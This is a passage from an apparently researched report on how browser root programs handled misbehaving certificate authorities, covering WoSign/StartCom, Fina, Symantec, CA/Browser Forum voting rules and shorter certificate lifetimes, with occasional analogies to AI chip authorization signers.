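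On 7 October WoSign finally admitted in a new incident report that it had backdated 64 certificates, some deliberately and others because bugs had triggered the same procedure. Wang himself had approved the Tyro certificates. *WoSign: updated report and discussion* (Markham, 2016) summarises the report.

Mozilla's figure of 62 and WoSign's of 64 are probably compatible. The 62 are all WoSign certificates, and StartCom's two for Tyro would bring the total to 64. Computest's testers triggered two of the 62, so Mozilla put the number WoSign had issued on purpose at 60. Before the main report, Mozilla's issue list gave a rough count of "probably 67".

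All this took about nine months from the first backdated certificates. The SCTs that exposed WoSign's backdating had been available since January, but nobody had a reason to compare them with the certificates' start dates until Computest happened to notice the strange date.

### The purchase of StartCom

Selling a CA was legal, and Mozilla's policy required only that the CA honestly report any change of ownership. *WoSign's Ownership of StartCom* (Markham, 2016) documented the undisclosed sale using company registers in three jurisdictions, which anyone could consult, some for a small fee.

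Two companies called StartCom CA Ltd were set up in August 2015, one in Hong Kong and one in Britain. WoSign owned the Hong Kong company, which owned the British one. Around 1 November, the British company acquired all the shares in the Israeli company that ran StartCom. Wang was the sole director of both the Israeli and the Hong Kong companies.

Mozilla had asked about the relationship in February 2016. Wang wrote that there had been no "change in legal ownership", and the next day he described the British company as just one of StartCom's shareholders. On 2 September he was still calling WoSign and StartCom two independent companies. When a former StartCom employee tried to publicize the sale, StartCom threatened legal action. After Markham published the records, Wang said the transaction was not finished, and WoSign later announced an "equity investment". A Hebrew-speaking lawyer who examined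 the documents for Mozilla confirmed that WoSign had owned 100% of StartCom since 1 November.

The certificates showed that the two businesses had merged in practice as well. The first digit of WoSign's serial numbers was always between 1 and 6, a pattern its published code did not explain. When StartCom reopened its website after the December upgrade, its serial numbers had the same pattern. The days when StartCom issued few certificates had also moved from Friday and Saturday, the Israeli weekend, to Saturday and Sunday.

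Had Mozilla removed only WoSign, the shared ownership would have let the same managers keep issuing certificates through StartCom. After the sale, both companies also voted on seven ballots in the CA/Browser Forum, which writes the Baseline Requirements. The forum's rules allowed only one vote per corporate group, but neither company's vote decided any of the seven ballots.

Qihoo 360, the Chinese company that controlled WoSign, promised to dismiss Wang and separate the two CAs, and it asked Mozilla to judge them separately. Markham was inclined to consider this because he thought StartCom had been reasonably well run before the sale. Ryan Sleevi, who had worked with him on the investigation, objected that a company could then put its misconduct into one subsidiary, keep the others trusted, and reorganize again after each incident. Markham replied that StartCom would have to share nothing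 with WoSign. Mozilla imposed the same restrictions on both CAs but offered to readmit StartCom sooner if it could prove its independence.

### What the auditor missed

CAs have to pass regular independent audits to stay in the root stores. WoSign's auditor, the Hong Kong office of Ernst & Young, did report some failings. Its reports listed 1,132 SHA-1 certificates that were valid for longer than the rules recommended, and 392 certificates with duplicate serial numbers.

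They did not cover the order system that let customers add unchecked domains. They also did not mention a second flaw that let applicants prove control of a website through any network port, including ports that an ordinary user of a shared machine can open. A researcher had used this flaw to obtain a certificate for a university. When Google looked at WoSign's certificates in April 2015, it found that all or most of them had wrong or missing policy identifiers. Google said that a competent auditor should have caught many of the problems it had found.

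Wang argued that such matters were "too technical" for most auditors. A reviewer who samples paperwork once a year may well overlook a bug in an order form, but WoSign knew about the GitHub certificates and had revoked them. Mozilla noted that a CA has to tell its auditors about known problems, and Sleevi pointed out that WoSign's managers had formally declared to the auditors that they were complying with the Baseline Requirements. The audit therefore depended partly on what WoSign chose to disclose, and it could do little against managers who were prepared to lie. Mozilla believed that WoSign had backdated certificates partly to make its next audit look clean.

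Mozilla concluded that the auditor, Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, had missed several things it should have found, and permanently stopped accepting that office's audits. The ban did not extend to the rest of Ernst & Young. Mozilla's *CA/Auditor Compliance* page still lists the ban and names no other auditor as disqualified.

### A cut-off date and a threat

WoSign offered to limit itself to the Chinese market. Mozilla refused, arguing that its users in China needed trustworthy CAs as much as anyone else.

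Removing the roots outright would have broken the many sites that used WoSign or StartCom certificates. In a similar case a year earlier, involving the Chinese CA CNNIC, Mozilla had listed existing customers whose certificates would keep working. Kathleen Wilson, who had the final decision at Mozilla, preferred not to do this again because of the large number of certificates and the short time available. Wilson (2016) instead proposed a cutoff date in *Remediation Plan for WoSign and StartCom*, and Mozilla confirmed it eleven days later in *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016). From version 51, Firefox would reject any certificate under the two companies' roots with a start date after 21 October 2016. Older certificates would keep working, except the known backdated ones, which Mozilla blocked individually. The rule also applied where another CA had cross-signed the roots,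 which avoided the gap in Mozilla's first DigiNotar update.

WoSign could apply again from 1 June 2017, and StartCom earlier if it convinced Mozilla that WoSign no longer controlled its staff or code. Both would need new audits, including a security audit of their issuing systems, and a written rule against backdating by more than a day. Every certificate would have to contain SCTs from one Google log and one independent log. Both companies would also need new roots because, as Ayer had argued, there might be more bad certificates under the old roots that nobody had found, and only new keys would exclude them.

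The cut-off had an obvious weakness because Firefox tested the start date, which the CA writes. The company had already been caught falsifying start dates and could evade the rule by doing it again. Mozilla acknowledged this in its report. It relied on the number of people who were now watching, and on a threat to immediately and permanently revoke trust in all the roots if anyone found further backdating, by any means.

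The threat was credible up to a point. WoSign and StartCom both hoped to return, so they had a lot to lose, and the recent investigation had shown that outsiders could spot a false date. But in 2016 a certificate didn't have to be in a public log to work in Firefox, and a backdated one on an obscure server might never have been noticed. Carrying out the threat would also have broken all the older certificates at once, the harm the cut-off was meant to avoid. The threat would not have deterred an intruder like DigiNotar's, who had no future in the business to protect. An AI chip that judged a dismissed signer's authorizations by the dates written in them would have the same weakness.

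Matt Palmer, a participant in the first public discussion, had already suggested in August that browsers could do better by ignoring WoSign's start dates, requiring SCTs, and treating the earliest SCT as the true date of issue. The date would then come from a log instead of the CA. Root programs later adopted cut-offs of this kind.

### Chrome, and the end of both companies' roots

Google chose the same cut-off date but was stricter about older certificates. According to Whalley, from Chrome 56 a certificate dated before 21 October would continue to work only if it met Chrome's CT requirements or belonged to a site on a list of known customers. A newly backdated certificate for any other site would therefore have needed SCTs, which would have put it on the public record. The stricter rule also meant that Chrome would reject some customers' legitimate certificates.

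Google said it would shorten the list in later versions until it trusted neither company at all. The Register reported on 7 July 2017 that the complete ban was two months away, which would put it about a year after GitHub's complaint.

Mozilla finished a little later. In August 2017, it announced in *Removing Disabled WoSign and StartCom Certificates from Firefox 58* that it would delete the roots in the version due in January 2018, even though the last of the old certificates would not have expired until January 2020. Mozilla described this as the planned final step and mentioned no further backdating. The threat may have worked, or nobody may have caught another case.

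Neither company regained its trusted status. WoSign tried, telling Mozilla that it had discarded its old issuing system and written new code. StartCom gave up in late 2017 and announced that it would stop issuing certificates.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

A case from 2025 shows that unauthorized certificates can go unnoticed even now that the major browsers require certificates to be logged. Cloudflare runs a free service at the network address 1.1.1.1 that translates website names into addresses for millions of devices. Anyone who impersonated it could see which sites people were looking up and send them to fake ones. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian CA, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission.

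Fina told Cloudflare that the certificates were internal tests and that someone had entered the addresses incorrectly. The certificates fit that account, as they named a fictional company called "TEST D.D." and mostly unregistered domains such as test1.hr. Fina also said it had kept the private keys in its own controlled environment and destroyed them. Cloudflare could not verify this, but it found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates in an attack.

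Fina revoked five of the twelve within about half an hour of issuing them and another four after several weeks. Three were still valid when the matter became public, the oldest issued on 24 May 2025. CyberInsider's *Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1 DNS privacy risked by unauthorized certificates*, which was published before the full number was known, dates all three to May, but Cloudflare's timeline lists only one from that month.

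The certificates were in the public logs, but more than 18 months passed between the first certificate and the first public mention, a post on the discussion site Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare's staff misfiled two reports over the next two days and reacted only on 3 September, after a message to a CT mailing list.

Cloudflare was better placed to notice than most organisations, because it operates CT logs and runs a monitoring service that warns customers of unexpected certificates. But the service did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Cloudflare also received so many notices about its own names that staff could not review them by hand, so it had not switched on alerts for all of its domains. For the same reason, a log of chip authorizations would need people paid to read it attentively.

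The logs contained the certificates only because Fina had submitted them. Browsers generally require SCTs, but most of the programs that query services like 1.1.1.1 do not, so they would also have accepted an unlogged certificate. Cloudflare called the detection "a lucky one". The security blog Unmitigated Risk was more favourable to CT, arguing that many such errors would stay invisible without it, and that nobody knows how many attackers have held back because a log would record what they did.

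Most browser users were never at risk, because Google, Mozilla and Apple did not have Fina in their root stores. Microsoft and an EU trust service provider did, so people using Edge and other Windows programs that rely on Microsoft's root store were exposed. Cloudflare notified Microsoft shortly after noon on 3 September, and about nine hours later Microsoft reported that it was blocking the certificates. Fina revoked the last three the next morning. Fina itself remained in Microsoft's root store, and Cloudflare urged the operators of every root store that included Fina to review whether it should stay.

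## Symantec, 2015–2018: removing an authority too large to switch off at once

Symantec, an American security company, entered the certificate business in 2010 by buying VeriSign's certificate unit for $1.28 billion, according to eWeek's *Symantec Selling SSL Certificate Business to DigiCert for $950M*. It sold certificates under the VeriSign, Thawte, GeoTrust and RapidSSL brands and had a far larger market share than DigiNotar. By 2017 Google and Mozilla had lost confidence in the certificates it issued, but so many sites used them that the two browser makers took until late 2018 to remove Symantec.

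### Test certificates for other people's domains

In 2015 Google complained that Symantec had signed a certificate for google.com without its permission. Symantec disclosed 23 test certificates for domains belonging to Google, the browser maker Opera and three other organisations, none of which had known about them. Google's staff then found several more "using only the Certificate Transparency logs and a few minutes of work" (Sleevi 2015, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*). Symantec searched again and announced another 164 certificates covering 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. But in a forum discussion (Stradling, Markham and Andrews 2015), Rob Stradling of the rival CA Comodo counted 184 certificates in Symantec's list of 164.

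Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, a list of findings whose accuracy Symantec confirmed, dates the practice to April 2009. Some Symantec testers could use old tools to request certificates that no one reviewed, and the staff who checked applications sometimes skipped steps for colleagues. Most of the certificates were for unregistered names, which the Baseline Requirements had allowed until April 2014. Those for real domains were more dangerous, because an employee with both a certificate and its private key could have impersonated the site. Symantec said its tool had never exposed private keys to employees, but Mozilla thought employees would have had access to them.

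Symantec dismissed three people. Google required Symantec to put every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016 into the CT logs, or Chrome might show a warning. Until then, Chrome had required this only for EV certificates. Browsers later used that date to decide which Symantec certificates to reject first.

### Four companies that could issue in Symantec's name

On 19 January 2017, a post on Mozilla's public forum reported additional questionable Symantec certificates. These were traced to CrossCert, a Korean company and one of four "registration authorities" that checked applicants on Symantec's behalf. Symantec had also let the four companies issue certificates under Symantec's intermediates, and the certificates did not show which company had issued them.

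CrossCert had signed some certificates without checking who controlled the domains, and others with misspelt names or filler such as "test" in the company details. Symantec's software flagged some of these orders, but CrossCert's employees overrode the flags, and Symantec had no procedure for reviewing the overrides. The investigation confirmed 127 bad certificates.

Symantec told Mozilla that it had relied on outside audits to check its partners, but those audits had large gaps. CrossCert had cut the scope of its audit to save money, leaving out some of the Symantec roots it could issue under, and Symantec didn't notice until 2017. Another partner, Certisur, had never had an audit against the Baseline Requirements. Certsuperior's auditor had found poorly trained staff, an insecure network and untrusted people with access to issuance, yet Symantec did not go back and check the certificates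 from that period. Only Certisign's audits appeared to be in order, though the latest was overdue. Mozilla considered it luck that CrossCert's failures had not occurred at the other partners.

Symantec had also been slow to deal with problems at other outside bodies. It had given the bank UniCredit its own intermediate CA, which lacked a proper audit and for months issued certificates that broke the rules. Symantec eventually ordered UniCredit to stop, but UniCredit issued one more certificate, and Symantec revoked the intermediate in October 2016. Since 2009 Symantec had also regularly cross-signed the US government's internal certificate system, which at the time included unaudited CAs. As far as Mozilla could tell, this made browsers accept every certificate in that system. After an outsider pointed this out in February 2016, Symantec let the cross-signature run until it expired that July.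 IdenTrust, which had made a similar cross-signature, revoked it about a week after Mozilla's warning.

Symantec's audit reports for 2015 had listed several of these problems, including missing audits at partners, but Mozilla had accepted the reports without objecting. Mozilla therefore decided that it could not fairly punish Symantec for those reports alone.

### 127 certificates or 30,000

In March 2017 Google wrote that an initial 127 certificates had "expanded to include at least 30,000". Symantec called Google's statements "exaggerated and misleading" and said the true number was 127 (iTnews' *Symantec slams Google's TLS cert penalty measures* quotes Symantec executive Roxane Divol).

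Google and Symantec were counting different things. According to Mozilla, CrossCert had issued more than 10,000 certificates and the other three partners more than 20,000, and Symantec had promised to recheck them. So 30,000 is roughly the number of certificates that poorly supervised companies had issued, and many may have been correct. Google introduced the figure as evidence of a growing "scope of misissuance", which made it sound like a count of proven errors.

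Symantec's figure of 127 is an accurate count of confirmed cases, but it is a minimum, like the 531 known forgeries at DigiNotar. For the three partners other than CrossCert, Symantec looked for faulty checks in the partners' own logs, which Mozilla thought might be unreliable given the state of some of the audits.

### How much of the web depended on Symantec

In its March 2017 proposal, reproduced in *Final Decision by Google on Symantec* (Markham, 2017), Google wrote that Symantec had issued more than 30% of the certificates valid in January 2015. It said the share had fallen since then but gave no exact figure for 2017. Google also cited Mozilla's measurements, in which Symantec certificates accounted for 42% of the certificate checks that Firefox performed, but warned that this figure overstated the likely disruption because a few very busy sites produce a large share of the checks.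 Symantec claimed to secure more than 80% of the world's e-commerce transactions. In December 2017, after the removal had begun, an internet scan by the security company Rapid7 (2017) still found about 7.3 million unexpired certificates from Symantec's three largest issuing brands.

The age of Symantec's roots also made them harder to remove. Symantec had acquired some of the first CAs, whose keys were in devices too old to recognise newer competitors. Some sites therefore could not easily find another CA that all their visitors' devices would accept.

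A root that few sites used was easier to remove. In December 2015 Google announced that it would distrust one of Symantec's old roots within weeks. Sleevi (2015), in *Proactive measures in digital certificate security*, explained that Symantec had asked for this because it wanted to use the root for other purposes, and that Symantec expected no website customers to be affected.

### From shorter certificates to full removal

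Google's first proposal, which Ryan Sleevi posted on 23 March 2017, would have left Symantec in business. Chrome would stop giving Symantec's EV certificates their special display for at least a year. It would also accept a Symantec certificate only if

notAfter − notBefore ≤ *L*

where notBefore and notAfter are the certificate's start and end dates. The limit *L* would fall from 1,023 days in Chrome 59 to 279 days, about nine months, in Chrome 64. Every customer with a longer certificate would have to replace it, and Symantec would have to check the customer again. New certificates could last nine months at most, so any further mistakes would expire fairly quickly.

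Symantec replied on 26 April with a counter-proposal, posted in the discussion Markham (2017) had opened, *Symantec Conclusions and Next Steps*. It offered outside audits of all its EV certificates and every certificate its four partners had issued, quarterly audits, and optional three-month certificates, but it did not propose distrust of any kind. It said that large customers had devices and mobile apps that would connect only to servers with certificates under particular Symantec roots. Some of these customers didn't know where all these dependencies were, and thought planning a move could take months or even years.

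Richard Wang of WoSign supported Symantec, writing that his own company was still replacing customers' certificates six months after it was distrusted. Another participant thought the problem was smaller than Symantec claimed. He said that devices that never use a browser's root store could keep using the old Symantec roots as a private system. The hard cases would be servers that had to work with both browsers and old devices, and he expected relatively few of those. He also argued that more audits would not be enough, because nobody, apparently including Symantec, knew everything that had been signed under the old roots. He proposed giving Symantec new roots and removing the old ones in stages.

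By May Google had moved toward a similar approach. Another company would issue Symantec's certificates on systems Symantec did not operate while Symantec rebuilt its own, and Chrome would gradually stop trusting all certificates from the old systems. The debate then turned to dates. Google had first suggested rejecting the oldest certificates in August 2017, and Mozilla proposed 1 December. Google's final plan, announced on 27 July by Darin Fisher, set the date at 17 April 2018. Fisher explained that October would have given site operators too little notice, and that releases around the turn of the year would have overlapped with the weeks when many companies freeze changes to their systems.

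Markham then asked Mozilla's forum whether Firefox should move sooner. Alex Gaynor replied that a company with a holiday freeze could replace its certificates before the freeze, and that Mozilla should not reward CAs for drawing out the process. J.C. Jones, who had also wanted to move faster, thought that an earlier date would achieve little while Chrome's much larger user base remained exposed, and that Mozilla would have to explain why sites worked in Chrome and failed in Firefox. On 1 August Mozilla adopted Google's dates but said it would have preferred an earlier date. Markham added that Mozilla would look unfavourably on last-minute requests for delay, and that it would not reconsider the timetable if Symantec's roots changed owners.

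### The three stages

In the first stage, starting on 1 December 2017, new website certificates for Symantec's customers had to come from the independently run systems to work in browsers. Chrome 65 rejected certificates that the old systems issued after that date. Symantec could still use its old roots to issue certificates for special customers with legacy equipment, as long as the certificates were kept away from browsers.

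In April 2018, Chrome 66 began rejecting Symantec certificates dated before 1 June 2016. These went first because they predated Google's logging requirement, so outsiders had no complete public record of the ordinary certificates in which to look for bad ones. *Symantec Legacy PKI*, a page by Chromium, the project that develops Chrome's code, calls them "the most at-risk". In December 2017, Rapid7 counted nearly 525,000 of them, only about 7% of the Symantec certificates it had found.

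Backdating was also less of a threat than it had been with WoSign's cut-off. Chrome 66 would have rejected a Symantec certificate dated before June 2016, and one with a later date would have had to appear in Certificate Transparency logs.

In October 2018, Chrome 70 rejected the remaining certificates from Symantec's old systems, whatever their dates. For example, a shop that had bought a three-year certificate in March 2016 had to replace it before Chrome 66. If it got the replacement from Symantec's old systems in the autumn of 2017, that certificate would fail in Chrome 70 and also need replacing. The shop could avoid the second replacement by waiting until December or going to another CA.

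The browser makers exempted a few subordinate CAs, which held intermediate certificates under Symantec's roots but were run by other organisations. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) describes them as independently operated and audited, and Mozilla (2018) identified their operators as Google and Apple. Symantec's poor supervision of its partners gave no reason to doubt certificates that Google and Apple had issued from their own systems. The only other companies that had held such intermediates were Intel, Aetna and UniCredit, and theirs had all expired or been revoked by April 2017.

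Firefox recognised the exempt CAs by their public keys, so nobody could use Symantec's root key to create another CA that Firefox would accept. The exemption therefore had a firmer basis than the one Mozilla gave the Dutch government in 2011 for certificates signed on DigiNotar's own servers.

### The sale to DigiCert

The day after Mozilla accepted the timetable, Symantec announced that it was selling the business to a competitor, DigiCert of Utah. Symantec (2017) gave the price as about $950 million in cash and about 30% of DigiCert's shares. Symantec had already chosen DigiCert to run the independent systems. Dark Reading's *Symantec Sells Digital Certificate Business to DigiCert* pointed out that the sale spared Symantec the work of rebuilding its own systems.

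A buyer of a CA normally wants its roots, because getting a new root into every browser and device takes years. But the most important browsers had already set a date after which Symantec's roots would be of little use for websites, so DigiCert was presumably paying mostly for the customers and brands.

The sale solved the replacement problem because browsers already trusted DigiCert's own roots. DigiCert offered customers free certificates under those roots, some still carrying a Symantec brand name. In *Our Latest Symantec Distrust Guidance*, it told customers that one such replacement would satisfy every browser. But if DigiCert relied on Symantec's checks on an applicant to issue a new certificate, Chrome limited that certificate to 13 months.

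### Unprepared sites and a postponement

Many website operators ignored the warnings until the last moment. In early March 2018, about 1% of the million most popular sites still had certificates that the first cut-off would break. Mozilla (2018) reported in July that this share had fallen below 0.15% by the time Firefox 60 applied the cut-off on 9 May. But 3.5% of the top million still had certificates that would fail in the final stage, due in Firefox 63 on 23 October. In August, Mozilla switched on the final stage in Nightly, its daily test version of Firefox, and users reported failures at sites including orange.fr and hsbc.fr. In September, Jeremy Rowley of DigiCert put the share still affected at 1–2% of domains in a similar list (Rowley, 2018, *Majority of Companies Prepared for Upcoming Chrome 70 Distrust of Symantec-Issued TLS*).

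On 10 October Mozilla postponed the final stage from Firefox 63 to Firefox 64. According to Mozilla's *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust* (2018), "well over 1%" of the top million sites were still not ready, even though replacements were free. Mozilla acknowledged that the delay carried a security risk but decided that breaking so many sites would be worse for its users. It therefore missed the common date, although in 2017 it had wanted a stricter schedule than Google's. Firefox 64 completed the removal in December (TechTarget's *Mozilla distrusts all Symantec certificates with Firefox 64 release*).

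Google kept to October, but the difference in practice was smaller than the gap between the dates. Chrome 70 at first rejected the certificates for only a small percentage of users, and Google raised this to 100% over several weeks. Google also let companies keep accepting the certificates on their own computers until 1 January 2019 (Google, *Distrust of the Symantec PKI*, 2018).

### Did its size protect Symantec?

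Several participants in Mozilla's forum thought Symantec was using its size as leverage. One wrote that it was still playing "too big to fail". Eric Mill accused it of "hardball tactics", saying it had answered questions late or not at all and had pressed Mozilla to suspend its own discussion until Google decided. In July 2017 Symantec had also urged customers to replace older certificates by 8 August, although, as Mill read it, Google's latest proposal would not have rejected any existing certificates that early. Mill suspected that Symantec was creating alarm to strengthen its bargaining position, but allowed that it might just have been disorganized.

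Firefox removed DigiNotar within days, but the Symantec certificates that Google considered most dangerous kept working for almost 15 months after the forum post of January 2017. Symantec's owners also received nearly a billion dollars and a large stake in the successor.

The two cases also differed in urgency. An attacker was already using a forged DigiNotar certificate when the browser makers acted, but no one showed that an attacker had used a bad Symantec certificate, so they had time to wait. Google kept the option of moving faster if new evidence of danger appeared. It also argued that sudden removals teach people to click past security warnings, because they meet so many at once. The share of popular sites affected fell from 1% to under 0.15% before the first cut-off, which suggests that the wait prevented a good deal of breakage. Progress was slower before the second cut-off, which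 suggests that some operators would have missed almost any deadline.

The negotiation also made the penalty heavier. Under the March proposal, Symantec could have kept issuing nine-month certificates from the same systems, but the July plan eliminated those systems. Symantec's size gave it more time and probably a better sale price, but did not prevent the removal of its roots.

If a thief had been using one of Symantec's keys in 2017, the browser makers would have had to choose between leaving users exposed and breaking a large part of the web overnight. It is not known which they would have chosen. The staged removal also depended on rival CAs that Symantec's customers could switch to. Customers of a sole signer of AI chip authorizations would have no such alternative, however long the notice period.

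### Google's own interests

Google was hardly a neutral judge, because Symantec had signed test certificates in Google's name and Google was one of the organisations running a subordinate CA under a Symantec root. Symantec's public complaint was instead that Google had singled it out. Divol suggested that Google wanted shorter certificate lifetimes for the whole industry, having failed to get them through a vote in the CA/Browser Forum. Softpedia's *Google intends to deprecate Symantec CA-issued certificates* quotes her as predicting that Google would try to impose them on everyone.

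The nine-month limit in the March proposal fitted that suspicion. But the limit also had a plausible security purpose, and Google probably would not have dropped it from the final plan if shorter lifetimes had been its main aim. Mozilla had documented Symantec's failings in its own investigation and wanted to act sooner than Google did. The SSL Store, a reseller that disclosed its long partnership with Symantec, concluded in *Official* (2017) that Symantec was "the victim of its own mistakes" and that Google had not acted unduly. Symantec's customers went mainly to DigiCert.

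The exemption for subordinate CAs is harder to judge, because Google benefited from a rule it had helped write. But the rule had a sound technical reason, and it also covered Apple. Mozilla applied the same exemption and said it expected to remove it in a later version of Firefox.

These facts make it unlikely that self-interest decided the outcome, but Google still held the power to decide it. In March Google had opened its proposal to public comment through its process for changes to web technology, which normally ends with approval by a group of reviewers. In July Fisher announced that Google would skip the approval step and treat the matter as "a product-level decision".

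## The CA/Browser Forum and the browser makers: who writes the rules and who removes

Google decided when Symantec would leave Chrome, but many of the rules that Symantec had broken came from the CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers vote together. The Forum writes the Baseline Requirements but cannot remove a CA. Only the root programs can do that, each for its own products and without a vote.

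### How the Forum votes

The Forum has no legal form and, according to its *Bylaws*, "no regulatory or industry powers over its members or others". In November 2026 its *Server Certificate Working Group*, which writes the Baseline Requirements, listed 54 CAs and ten makers of software that relies on certificates as members. The CAs include specialist companies such as DigiCert, the payment company Visa and a South Korean ministry. The software makers include Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla.

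To change a rule, a member needs two other members to endorse the proposal. At least seven days of discussion follow, then seven days of voting on a public mailing list. Each organisation has one vote, and the CAs and the software makers vote as separate groups. If *y* members of a group vote yes and *n* vote no, the proposal passes only if

CAs: *y* / (*y* + *n*) ≥ 2/3

software makers: *y* ≥ (*y* + *n*)/2 + 1

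Abstentions don't count in either formula. Each group must cast at least one yes vote, and more than half of the recently active members must take part. Nine of 25 voting CAs can block a proposal, as can two of four voting browser makers. Neither group can therefore get a change through the Forum if the other opposes it. Website owners and ordinary users have no vote as such, but anyone can read the mailing list, and people who sign the Forum's intellectual-property agreement can join the discussions.

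### Deadlines for revoking bad certificates

The Baseline Requirements also give CAs deadlines for revoking their own bad certificates. Under the clause *Reasons for Revoking a Subscriber Certificate*, a CA has 24 hours in the most serious cases, such as when it learns that its check of who controls a domain was unreliable. If a certificate breaks the rules in a less dangerous way, the CA should revoke it within 24 hours and must do so within five days.

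CAs don't always meet these deadlines. In 2024 DigiCert reported that it would not revoke every certificate in a misissued batch within five days. In another case it missed the 24-hour deadline because several large customers could not install replacements in time. A commenter in *DigiCert*, a thread on Mozilla's public bug tracker, Bugzilla, complained that DigiCert had first said it did not expect to miss the deadline and had then given "the same old list of reasons". DigiCert (2025) has since advised against using publicly trusted certificates on systems that can't handle prompt revocation. The Forum cannot punish a CA that is late, so the deadlines matter only as far as root programs enforce them.

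Even revoking a certificate on time may protect few people. The Baseline Requirements require a CA to give the reason as "superseded" when it revokes a certificate for a faulty domain check or a breach of the rules. But Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) says that Chrome by default blocks revoked website certificates if the stated reason is "key compromise" or "privilege withdrawn", and that Google may add other reasons later. A certificate properly revoked as misissued can therefore keep working in Chrome until it expires.

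### Certificates that expire sooner

The CA/Browser Forum therefore voted in April 2025 to make certificates expire sooner. Its *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records that 25 CAs voted in favour, five abstained and none voted against. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also voted in favour. Entrust, one of the CAs that abstained, still had a vote on the rules even though Google had decided the year before to remove it from Chrome, the most widely used browser.

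The maximum lifetime had been 398 days. Helme, in *Shorter certificates are coming*, sets out the steps:

| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

The CA/Browser Forum (2026) confirmed in July 2026 that the first reduction had taken effect. Clint Wilson (2024) of Apple, who proposed the ballot, explained in *Ballot SC-081 Input Requested* that a 47-day limit would let CAs issue 45-day certificates without coming too close to the limit, and that websites which renew after two-thirds of the lifetime would do so every 30 days. CAs will also have to check control of a domain more often. They could previously rely on one check for 398 days, but by 2029 they will have to repeat it after 10 days.

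The ballot's supporters argued that a certificate records what was true on the day the CA issued it. The domain can later change hands, or the CA may have made a mistake, and a short lifetime limits how long an incorrect certificate remains usable. They also argued that revocation depends on several parties acting promptly, while browsers enforce expiry dates on their own. Website operators will need software that renews certificates automatically.

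Helme had hoped the ballot would pass but had not necessarily expected it to. No CA opposed it, which is surprising because Google had earlier failed to get shorter certificate lifetimes through a Forum vote. Some CAs may have thought the browser makers would impose the limit anyway, though the vote alone isn't evidence of that.

Shorter lifetimes will make removals faster too. Suppose a root program stops accepting new certificates from a CA at time *T* but lets the old ones run out. If *L* is the maximum lifetime, the last of them stops working no later than

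*T* + *L*

When the maximum certificate lifetime, *L*, is 398 days, a removed CA's certificates can remain in use for 13 months. With a maximum of 47 days, they will all expire in under seven weeks. An AI chip that stopped accepting new signatures from a dismissed signer could likewise run on an authorization that signer had already issued until it expired.

### What Google reserves to itself

Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires CAs to follow the Baseline Requirements and adds stricter rules, several of which address weaknesses that earlier cases had exposed. Since 15 June 2026, a CA has had to submit every draft website certificate to a Certificate Transparency log before issuing the final one. It must tell Google at least 30 days before a sale or change of control, where the law allows, and must not assume the buyer will inherit Chrome's trust. It also needs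 Google's approval before it cross-signs the key of an organisation that is not in Chrome's root store, or gives an outside organisation an intermediate of its own.

Google can be stricter than the Forum, but it acknowledges in its policy that no single organisation, including Google, can grant exceptions to the Baseline Requirements. In practice, Google can still be somewhat lenient, because it alone decides how Chrome treats a CA that breaks them.

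Google includes and removes roots "as it deems appropriate at its sole discretion". Its test is whether a root's benefit to Chrome's users outweighs the risk of keeping it, and a CA can fail that test without having done anything wrong. In *Chrome Browser Update* (2025), a presentation to the Forum, Google said it would remove roots that nobody was really using. An unused root doesn't benefit users, but someone could still steal its key.

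Browser makers can also remove authorities faster than before. Firefox users needed a new version of the browser to stop trusting DigiNotar. Between Chrome 105 and Chrome 115, Google moved Chrome on most computers from the operating system's list of roots to Google's own list. Google can now change that list without releasing a new version of Chrome, and most copies receive the change within 24 hours.

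This reach has gaps. On iPhones and iPads, Apple does not let Chrome use Google's list. Some companies have switched off automatic updates of browser components, so their computers receive a removal only when they install a new version of Chrome. A company can also install a removed root on its own machines, overriding Google's decision. This does little harm on the web, because the company risks only its own connections. If the owner of an AI chip could do the same with a dismissed signer's key, the dismissal would have no effect on that chip.

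### From incident report to cut-off

DigiNotar's removal took days and began with an attack. A removal for poor conduct now usually builds up over months or years:

1. The CA breaks a rule, or someone else notices that it has. Chrome's policy obliges the CA to publish an incident report in Bugzilla, regardless of how much harm it thinks the fault did. The report gives a timeline, the affected certificates, the underlying cause, and a list of promised repairs with dates. If the CA then misses a revocation deadline, it has to file a second report about that.
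2. Root program staff, rival CAs and independent researchers read the report and ask questions in the same thread. The CA has to answer them in public.
3. Each root program judges the CA's record over time. Google assesses incidents case by case and considers how the CA responded as well as what went wrong.
4. The root program announces the removal and a cut-off date, so that websites have time to change to another CA.
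5. The browser rejects certificates issued after the cut-off and continues to accept older ones until they expire. Google then deletes the root.

*Déjà Vu in the WebPKI*, a practitioner's commentary on Unmitigated Risk, explains why the third step rarely depends on one incident. CAs that lose their place tend to report a superficial cause such as "we had a bug", repeat the mistake, and fail to deliver the repairs they promised. Some argue during an incident that the rule should change, or that breaking it did not affect security. On this view, a root program can forgive an error but can't keep relying on a CA that doesn't find out why the error happened.

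Chrome rejects a certificate if its earliest signed certificate timestamp (SCT) is later than the cut-off, a method that Matt Palmer suggested in 2016. An independent log dates the SCT, so the cut-off no longer depends on the CA's honesty, as it did under Firefox's rule for WoSign.

A CA could try to get around the cut-off in two ways. It could obtain SCTs for draft certificates before the cut-off and sign the certificates afterwards. But each draft contains the website's name and public key, and the logs publish it, so the CA would have to plan every certificate in advance and publicly. The CA could also persuade a log's operator to sign a false date. One dishonest operator would be enough, because Chrome uses the earliest SCT, but the log's append-only record would show that the entry had arrived late or was missing.

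The logs also help investigators find what an intruder has signed. Nobody could list this for DigiNotar, which made it impossible to rescue. Chrome rejects publicly trusted certificates without SCTs, so the logs should contain nearly every certificate from a removed CA that Chrome would still accept. Investigators can search the logs for forgeries and block them individually.

### Entrust, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock

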